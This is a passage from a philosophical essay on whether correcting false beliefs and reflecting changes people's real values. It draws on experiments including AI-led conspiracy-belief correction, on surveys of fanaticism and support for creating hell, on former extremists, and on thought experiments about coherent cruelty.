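The clearest evidence that correction can last comes from a study of beliefs about facts. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and their evidence for it, then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their mind. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not weakened two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2 per cent true and none false.

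According to many earlier theories, people adopt conspiracy beliefs to meet psychological needs, so facts would do little to change their minds. This experiment suggests that many believers had never seen a good answer to their particular evidence. In a 2025 follow-up, Costello and colleagues varied the model's instructions and found that the effect disappeared when the model had to persuade people without facts and evidence.

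In another experiment, from 2026, Costello and a larger group of researchers had more than 2,700 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. The model argued against the theory with some people and for it with others, and was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. A conversation that corrected the false claims could undo the increase in belief, and the model was much less able to spread a false theory when told to use only accurate information. So a person who changes her mind after a conversation like this has not necessarily corrected an error. That also depends on whether what she heard was true, which she usually can't tell from how convinced she feels.

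None of these experiments measured what participants valued for its own sake. Some asked what people intended to do, such as whether they would argue with other believers, but a change in belief can change an intention without changing any values. To find out whether correction changes values, researchers would have to measure both beliefs and values. For example, they could recruit people who dislike a minority and believe a false story about it, correct the story, and ask some months later how they feel about the minority. If the dislike went away with the belief, it was probably based on the error. If it remained, correcting this belief was not enough to change how they feel.

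### Order, framing and borrowed reasons

In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether longer reflection and more knowledge protect people from irrelevant influences. They gave more than 300 professional philosophers, along with other academics and members of the public, pairs of similar moral cases in different orders. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people. Somebody can save them in one case by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other only by pushing a person into its path. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge the diversion more harshly.

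The order affected philosophers at least as much as anyone else. It even affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, including the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. These experimental results parallel the path dependence in the models of reflection.

In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested whether reflection would help by making some participants pause and encouraging them to consider different versions of each case and different ways of describing it. The order of the cases still affected participants' answers, and so did whether a description of the same outcome mentioned people saved or people dying. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or already had a stable opinion. A pause in an online survey allows far less reflection than years of work on a problem,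 but many of these philosophers had already done that work. The result is hard to reconcile with the hope that long study alone will remove such influences.

People can also reason sincerely in support of a position they don't hold. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in Sweden to mark how far they agreed with moral statements on a paper form. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had supported a position appeared to have opposed it. When the researchers asked participants to explain their answers, 69 per cent failed to notice at least one reversal. Many argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

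Some of them may have had no firm view to begin with, or have been too polite to complain about the form. But a later study by Strandberg and colleagues suggests that defending a view can also change it. The researchers secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to political questions, and participants left half of these reversals uncorrected. A week later, the opinions of those who had not corrected the false answers had shifted towards them. The shift was considerably larger if they had also given reasons for the false answers.

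This is a problem for any standard that, like Watson's, relies on what a person can defend when calm. These people were calm and, as far as anyone could tell, honest, but they didn't know they were making up reasons for an answer that wasn't their own. Asking the same person again later is a better test if nobody reminds her of what she said before and we give more weight to reasons she returns to without prompting.

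### Kornblith's case against reflection

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith uses results like these in *On Reflection* (2012) to argue that philosophers greatly overrate reflection. He holds that a way of forming beliefs is valuable only if it reliably leads to the truth. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, divides the critique into two arguments. One is about introspection, and runs roughly as follows:

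1. Reflection is valuable only insofar as it is reliable.
2. It is reliable only if people can reliably identify the reasons for which they hold their beliefs.
3. Psychology shows that they can't.
4. Therefore, reflection has little or no value as a way of finding the truth.

The evidence for the third premise includes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in which shoppers compared stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair four times as often as the leftmost, but they explained their choice by the knit, weave or workmanship, and nobody mentioned position. The other argument is that reflection often has no effect, or fails to change people's minds for the better.

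Ambardekar accepts the psychological evidence but rejects the second premise of the argument about introspection. In one of Kornblith's own examples, a juror stops to consider whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict. She doesn't have to know why she is inclined to convict, because her question is about whether the evidence supports the verdict, not about her own mind. Even if she is biased without knowing it, she may still notice that an alibi has not been explained.

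This reply works well for juries but less well for reflective values. The widow wants to know what she cares about as well as whether some evidence supports a conclusion, so it matters whether she opposes the marriage out of loyalty to custom or fear of being alone. If she is as bad at identifying her own motives as the shoppers were, she could think for a long time and still put the custom first only because it sounds more respectable. She can check her factual beliefs without looking inwards, so Kornblith's argument is much weaker against the demand for corrected beliefs than against the demand for long private deliberation.

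Ambardekar treats the argument about effects as more serious, and agrees that reflection has to be able to change people's minds for the better. Ambardekar replies that Kornblith's evidence concerns people reflecting alone. Two people who disagree and ask each other for reasons are also reflecting, and nobody has shown that this fails. Ambardekar claims only that Kornblith hasn't ruled out that social reflection is reliable overall, and doesn't claim to have proved that it is.

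America in One Room gives the reply some support, since discussion changed opinions that information alone had barely moved in earlier polls. But a change of opinion is not necessarily an improvement. For a factual belief, we can check whether the new view is closer to the truth, as the fact-checker did for GPT-4 Turbo's claims. An idealising subjectivist has no such check for the values that remain once the facts are right, so for her the experiments can show that social reflection changes opinions, but not that it reliably improves them.

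### Who decides which self is the true one

Interpreting these experiments requires deciding which of a person's attitudes are really hers, and people's own moral values affect that judgement. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) asked participants how far different behaviours reflected a person's "true self", or who that person is deep down. Participants were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad, so those with different values disagreed about which behaviour revealed the same person's true self.

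In another of their experiments, a man's beliefs and feelings about homosexuality conflict. Some philosophers would identify his true self with what he believes on reflection, and others with what he feels most deeply. Participants tended to see whichever side they agreed with as part of his true self, rather than consistently favouring belief or feeling. In effect, they treated a belief they disapproved of as something his upbringing had imposed on him, not as his real value.

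Julian De Freitas and colleagues later found the same belief in a good true self in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as well as the United States, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity. These findings don't prove that the ordinary idea of a true self is confused, since it may be partly a moral idea about the best a person is capable of. If so, it is a poor guide to a person's actual values, which can be bad.

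The experiments did not ask participants to choose a standard of reflection, but the same tendency could easily affect that choice. Someone who welcomes refugees and reads that Republican support for admitting fewer of them fell from 65 to 34 per cent in Dallas may conclude that deliberation revealed what these Republicans really cared about. Someone who wants fewer refugees may conclude that a weekend of social pressure, in a hotel far from home, temporarily hid what they cared about. The first person could then defend a strict general standard and the second a loose one, each sincerely believing that the results had not influenced the choice.

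We can test them on another change from the same weekend, when support for the newborns' bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent among Democrats. If the first reader thinks the weekend in Dallas revealed the Republicans' real values, she should say the same about the Democrats, even if she likes the bond. A reader who dismisses the change on refugees as the effect of a strange hotel should dismiss this one too. Anyone who applies different standards to the two cases is probably judging the values people ended up with rather than how they reflected.

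She could also try to fix her standard before she looks at any results, which would limit the bias. But if Ripstein is right that we can't choose among idealisations without looking at what they produce, she may commit herself to a procedure that any sensible person would reject after seeing its results. As a compromise, she could let results count against a standard, but include some results that she dislikes and would have to accept, chosen by people who disagree with her.

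## Cruel and fanatical values: surveys, case histories and thought experiments

Suppose a man hates a minority in his town because he believes that its members poisoned a well and killed several children. The story is false, but he has never doubted it. When he is calm, he says that he wants them all driven out, and he means it. His hatred is one of his real values on a loose standard, but it may not be on a strict one, because it depends on a mistake.

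The man's case raises the same question as the widow's opposition to her son's marriage, but it is harder and more serious. He might refuse to listen to anyone who tells him that the water was clean, or he might accept it and still hate his neighbours.

### Why knowing more might not change a fanatic

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines a fanatic by three traits: complete certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. People have these traits to different degrees. The essay mentions a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who isn't certain of his beliefs and so could still change his mind.

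The essay argues that idealising a fanatic's preferences would not necessarily make them less fanatical, mainly because many fanatics seem to want vindication more than truth. When the world conflicts with their beliefs, they try to change the world. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come true.

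The essay's main example is the leader of a theocratic state who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people, and nothing in his life suggests that he cares much about the truth. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. The question is whether an AI acting in his best interests would instead try to spare him this misery and reshape the world to match his beliefs.

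This example mixes separate questions. Learning the truth might well be bad for him, and he probably doesn't want to learn it, but a strict standard concerns what he would want if he knew it. We can answer that without telling him anything. If he knew the truth, some of his cruelty would lose its purpose. For example, he allows guards to rape women prisoners before their execution because he believes this ensures their damnation, and he would no longer have that reason if he knew there was no damnation.

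The essay's argument is stronger against a procedure that the fanatic controls. In the essay, preference idealisation adds knowledge and reflection, but it also brings a person closer to their own ideal of themselves. These changes conflict if that ideal is to be unshakeable, and the essay mostly assumes that the wish to be unshakeable would prevail. A note acknowledges that another procedure might enforce neutral learning. Some fanatics might even agree to this if told that more knowledge could only prove them right. The essay suggests that such a procedure would be hard to design, though, because fanatics are skilled at fitting contrary evidence into their existing beliefs.

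Paul Katsafanas's *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (2019) helps explain why fanatics resist rational criticism. He criticises an older view, which he finds in Locke, Kant and others, that a fanatic is someone with an unwavering ideal that he won't submit to such criticism. By that definition, a gentle monk who tolerates everyone but will never reconsider his faith would be a fanatic. Katsafanas thinks fanatics differ from the monk in three ways. They need to treat their values as unconditional to preserve their identity, they feel threatened when other people don't share those values, and they identify with a group that does.

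If Katsafanas is right, a fanatic has a motive to avoid doubt whatever the evidence, because he could lose his friends and his sense of who he is. His account also suggests that strict standards shouldn't treat a closed mind as a distortion in itself. A rule that removed every value its holder refuses to question would also remove the monk's faith, and perhaps a mother's love for her child.

### Fanatics and conquerors

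A commenter on the fanaticism essay objected that people can commit atrocities without much ideology. The commenter argued that the Mongols just wanted an empire, so abolishing fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. A co-author replied that fanatics are still the greater danger, because mere conquerors have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and would in principle be open to compromise, reflection and having their preferences idealised.

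The reply may be right that conquerors would be more willing to reflect, but reflection might not change them. Someone who wants to rule because he enjoys ruling needn't believe anything false, so correcting his beliefs might not change his ambition. The man who hates his neighbours because of the well is less likely to agree to reflect, but learning the truth might change him much more. A strict standard could therefore remove more of a fanatic's values than of a conqueror's.

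### A survey about creating hell

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates very roughly that 6 to 12 per cent of the world's population are fanatics, based mainly on surveys about support for violence. It also reports a new survey about extreme punishment, which covered 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The researchers kept only 1,084, about a third. They excluded people who failed attention checks, did not report answering with complete honesty or gave an invalid age. They also excluded people whose answers for the shares of humanity that deserve extreme happiness and endless pain added up to more than 110 per cent.

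One question was whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. To meet the essay's main criterion, respondents had to do three things:

- agree with creating hell
- choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain
- answer that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever

Between 11 and 14 per cent of the remaining respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The figures were slightly lower for two similar statements about building a system of endless pain. Support for creating hell correlated with sadism (0.25) and with the view that some people, texts or traditions are always correct and should never be doubted (0.32).

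According to the essay, such answers are unreliable. Among the 13 per cent of the Pakistani sample who passed the checks, 51 per cent agreed with creating hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "forever", and only 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. The samples were also unrepresentative. Atheists and agnostics made up 39 per cent of respondents on one of the American online panels, compared with about 14 per cent on another, and the lower figure is much closer to the national one. Some people may have rushed through the survey for the money and treated the question as a way to express disapproval of evil.

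Even with perfect data, the survey would measure people's present answers, not their reflective values. Nobody checked that respondents were calm, gave them a day to think, or asked them again later, so their answers don't meet even a loose standard and are even weaker evidence of what they would want under a strict one. The question does remove one factual assumption, because people who agree want the punishment even if hell doesn't already exist. But they may still be assuming that God would approve, that the threat would deter people, or that the wicked could have chosen otherwise. Researchers could ask them what they would want if each of these assumptions were false, then ask again a month later. Researchers could also ask about one person in the ten-thousandth year of his punishment.

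The survey still gives some reason for concern. A quick answer can be sincere, and the essay points out that with a sufficiently powerful AI, acting on a preference might take no more effort than answering a survey.

The essay also argues that many people who aren't fanatics give evidence little priority. A standard that relies on a person's own desire for truth will do little for someone who lacks that desire. The essay claims that around 20 per cent of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should be based on evidence, citing a 2020 article by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues. Pennycook's team asked Americans recruited online how far they agreed with statements such as that people should always consider evidence against their beliefs. According to the essay's note, 19.2 per cent scored below the midpoint of the scale. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because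 some of these people may only be lukewarm about changing their minds, and American internet users are a narrow basis for a claim about the West.

The essay also cites the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, in which 30 per cent of Americans said they would stick with their religious beliefs if science conflicted with them. More than half of Iranians and over 90 per cent of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right in such conflicts. These answers don't show how many people would keep a belief they knew to be false. Someone who thinks scientists must be mistaken whenever they contradict scripture may care a great deal about truth but disagree with them about where to find it. Reflection that met a strict standard could still change her values, because they depend on something she believes to be true.

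### Taking away the false beliefs

The case for a strict standard starts with the many false beliefs that fanatics hold. Many Nazis believed that Jews had betrayed Germany in the First World War and were conspiring to dominate the world. The Islamic State group spent resources defending Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because of a prophecy that the final battle would happen there. Someone who kills because he thinks he is defending his family from a conspiracy would lose that reason if he learned that there was no conspiracy.

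Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, makes a more general argument of this kind about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal described earlier. His version of reflection removes the pressures of holding power as well as errors. He imagines that Putin has everything he wants, no longer needs to defend his power, and can learn any fact and make himself wiser. He expects that Putin, like most people, would then want a world full of flourishing people. He argues that much of what looks like evil in dictators comes from what they have to do to stay in power, such as buying off cronies and crushing rivals.

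Habryka accepts that religious zealots may be an exception, but thinks few people would keep believing in hell if they knew everything about the world. A commenter replied that the desire for hell may no longer depend on belief in God. It might have begun as obedience and become part of how someone pictures a just world. If so, it would survive the discovery that God does not exist, much as the widow's attachment to custom survives what she learns about foreign property law.

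Another commenter imagined a man with an overwhelming urge to keep Bob in pain. When the man starts to reflect, he correctly realises that he might let go of this urge and that Bob would then suffer less, so he chooses a way of reflecting that locks in his hatred. Habryka thought this sounded like a dysfunctional loop, which few people would endorse. The commenter thought it would depend on the person, since some would be glad to lose such an urge and others would see it as part of themselves.

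Other commenters doubted that Putin would reflect on his values at all, since he could make himself more intelligent and better informed but leave his values alone, and his present values would make it rational to protect them. This is a good reason not to rely on a real dictator to reflect, but it is a weaker objection to a strict definition of his values, which only requires that there be an answer to what he would conclude if he did reflect.

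### People who left

Former extremists provide some evidence about what happens when people lose false beliefs. R. Derek Black grew up at the centre of American white nationalism. Black's father, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, founded Stormfront, the movement's best-known website. Black created its pages for children and later hosted a radio show. In 2010 Black went to New College of Florida, where many students shunned Black after discovering this background. But Matthew Stevenson, an Orthodox Jewish student, invited Black to his regular Sabbath dinners, where he avoided arguing about white nationalism. According to *Rising Out of Hatred* (2018), the journalist Eli Saslow's account of Black's story, another student, Allison Gornik, argued against Black's claims about race and sent studies that contradicted them. Black publicly renounced white nationalism in 2013.

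This fits what a strict standard would predict, since Black's values depended partly on factual claims and Black gave them up when faced with evidence against those claims. But Black had defended these views in public for years without abandoning them. Friendship may have made Black willing to take the evidence seriously, and the anger of other students may have helped, so this one case can't show whether the evidence alone would have been enough. The movement also claimed that science was on its side, so Black already accepted in principle that evidence mattered, which the theocrat of 2040 may not.

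Someone who believes in infallible scripture can also change their values. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small Kansas congregation known for picketing funerals with signs condemning gay people. In *Unfollow* (2019), she describes her online conversations with David Abitbol, a Jewish blogger. He asked how her church could call for the death penalty for gay people when Jesus had said that only someone without sin should cast the first stone, and he pointed out that dead people could not repent. She could not reconcile these points with the church's position, and she left in 2012. Abitbol showed her a contradiction in her own beliefs without appealing to an outside authority, which suggests that some fanatics' own standards may be enough to start changing their values.

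Larger studies suggest that a change of belief is often not the main reason people leave extremist groups. Mary Beth Altier and colleagues (2017) examined 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been involved in terrorism. Disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions, disagreements with other members and burnout were more common reasons for leaving than loss of belief in the ideology. Researchers distinguish disengagement (no longer taking part) from deradicalisation (giving up the extremist beliefs), because a man who leaves because he can't stand his commander may keep all his values.

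Others give up the beliefs but keep some of the reactions that went with them. Pete Simi and colleagues (2017) interviewed 89 former American white supremacists, and many described unwanted hostile thoughts and feelings that persisted after they left. On Frankfurt's standard, this hatred is no longer theirs, because they don't want it to move them. By Brandt's test, it would be rational if no amount of information could remove it.

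Research on rehabilitation programmes can at least compare people who received different amounts of help. David Webber and colleagues (2018) studied detained members of the Tamil Tigers, a defeated separatist army in Sri Lanka. Detainees in a full rehabilitation programme became less extreme over a year than those who received very little of it. But the programme included education and job training, so we can't attribute the change to corrected beliefs. Detainees also had an obvious reason to give answers their captors would like.

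All of this evidence suffers from selection effects. People who reconsider their cause and become more committed don't write memoirs about leaving it, and researchers rarely meet those who leave quietly. Former members may also misremember or misunderstand their reasons, as the shoppers who chose stockings did. Amir has had three decades in prison to think about killing Rabin and has reportedly never expressed regret. The known exits show that some fanatics' values can change under better conditions for reflection, but we can't infer from them how many others would change.

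### Cruelty without a mistake

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything is committed, on reflection, to valuing the humanity of others. Gibbard answered her in 1999 with an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose sole aim is to make other people suffer. This Caligula is ideally coherent, and we can suppose that he also knows all the relevant facts. Gibbard argued that consistency alone gives him no reason to stop.

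In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Sharon Street accepts that the coherent Caligula has most reason to torture people for fun, because she holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values. The rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop him. Street also thinks that we fail to imagine how strange he would be, more like an alien than a Roman emperor. Real people who enjoy cruelty usually also want friends, respect and safety, and feel sympathy for someone, but he would have none of these concerns.

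This Caligula's cruelty doesn't depend on an error, so better information could not remove it. Michael Smith could reply that Caligula isn't fully rational, since Smith expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires. A realist could say that Caligula fails to see a truth about suffering. But an idealising subjectivist who rejects both replies has to accept that cruelty is what he really values. She can still refuse to help him, much as Harsanyi refused to count sadistic preferences.

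Real people are probably much less single-minded than this. Habryka guesses there is about a 3 per cent chance that Putin wants people to suffer for its own sake. Some commenters thought cruelty was much more common and knew people who loved crushing others' wills. But another participant pointed out that a desire could be part of ordinary human nature and still reliably disappear on reflection.

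One suggested test is whether a person would still want something if it no longer made them feel good. Parents look after their children even when it is miserable, but a sadist who began to feel awful whenever he dominated someone would probably stop. If so, he might accept a harmless way of getting the good feeling he used to get from dominating people. Many fanatics would not accept such a substitute, since they are willing to suffer and die for their cause.

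### Whose standards should govern?

Reflection by a fanatic's own standards may leave his fanaticism intact, while reflection by an outsider's may replace it with values he wouldn't recognise as his. He has historical grounds to distrust outsiders. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed some political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and treated their desire to reform society as a symptom. At least some of the psychiatrists seem to have believed they were removing a distortion. Defining someone's values by idealised reflection doesn't require interfering with the actual person, but whoever writes the definition may similarly classify their opponents' convictions as errors.

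We can reduce this risk by separating facts from values. An outsider who tells the man that the well was clean imposes a procedural condition, because the man still responds with the loyalties and feelings he already has. But if the outsider decides in advance that hatred can't be among anyone's real values, he has chosen part of the answer for the man.

The man may refuse to accept that they didn't poison the well, but we can still ask him, "If they hadn't poisoned the well, would you still want them gone?" If he sincerely says no, his hatred depends on the story, and he has little reason to call the hatred his own once the story is false. If he says yes, he may have other reasons for hating them, or he may be unable to take the question seriously. A few people might say they would keep their cause even if they knew it was based on a lie, but many fanatics insist that their beliefs are true.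 *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that Lenin declared Marxist doctrine "omnipotent because it is true". Someone who defends a doctrine this way can't easily say that its truth doesn't matter.

This also helps with Carlsmith's altruist, who refuses to read a novel that would turn her into an egoist. Her refusal looks similar to the fanatic's, but his hatred depends on a false belief about the well, whereas her altruism doesn't depend on a false belief that the novel would correct. A standard can therefore uphold her refusal and override his without assuming that altruism is better than hatred.

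The theocrat is a harder case because the disputed belief is religious. If his God exists and commands what he says, full information would confirm many of his values. If not, he may be as mistaken as the man with the well. A strict definition gives an answer either way, but anyone who applies it has to decide whether the belief is true, and a believer and an atheist would each think the other had left the theocrat with a false belief.

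The table compares four sources of hatred or cruelty. "His own conditions" means that the person decides what information to consider and how to reflect.

| Source | Calm endorsement | His own conditions | Relevant false beliefs corrected | Cruelty excluded in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false story about a well | Remains | *Not settled* | Gone, if nothing else supports it | Gone |
| A supposed divine command, for someone who thinks doubt is a sin | Remains | Remains | *Depends on whether the command is real* | Gone |
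| A desire for endless punishment that no longer depends on God | Remains | Remains | Remains, if it depends on no other error | Gone |
| The coherent Caligula's aim | Remains | Remains | Remains | Gone |

When we correct people's false beliefs, the results differ from person to person because they depend on what supports each person's values. If we instead exclude cruelty in advance, we get the same result for everyone and learn nothing about what any of them values. We also don't need that exclusion to protect anyone, because the man's neighbours have a right to stay in their homes even if hating them is one of his real values.
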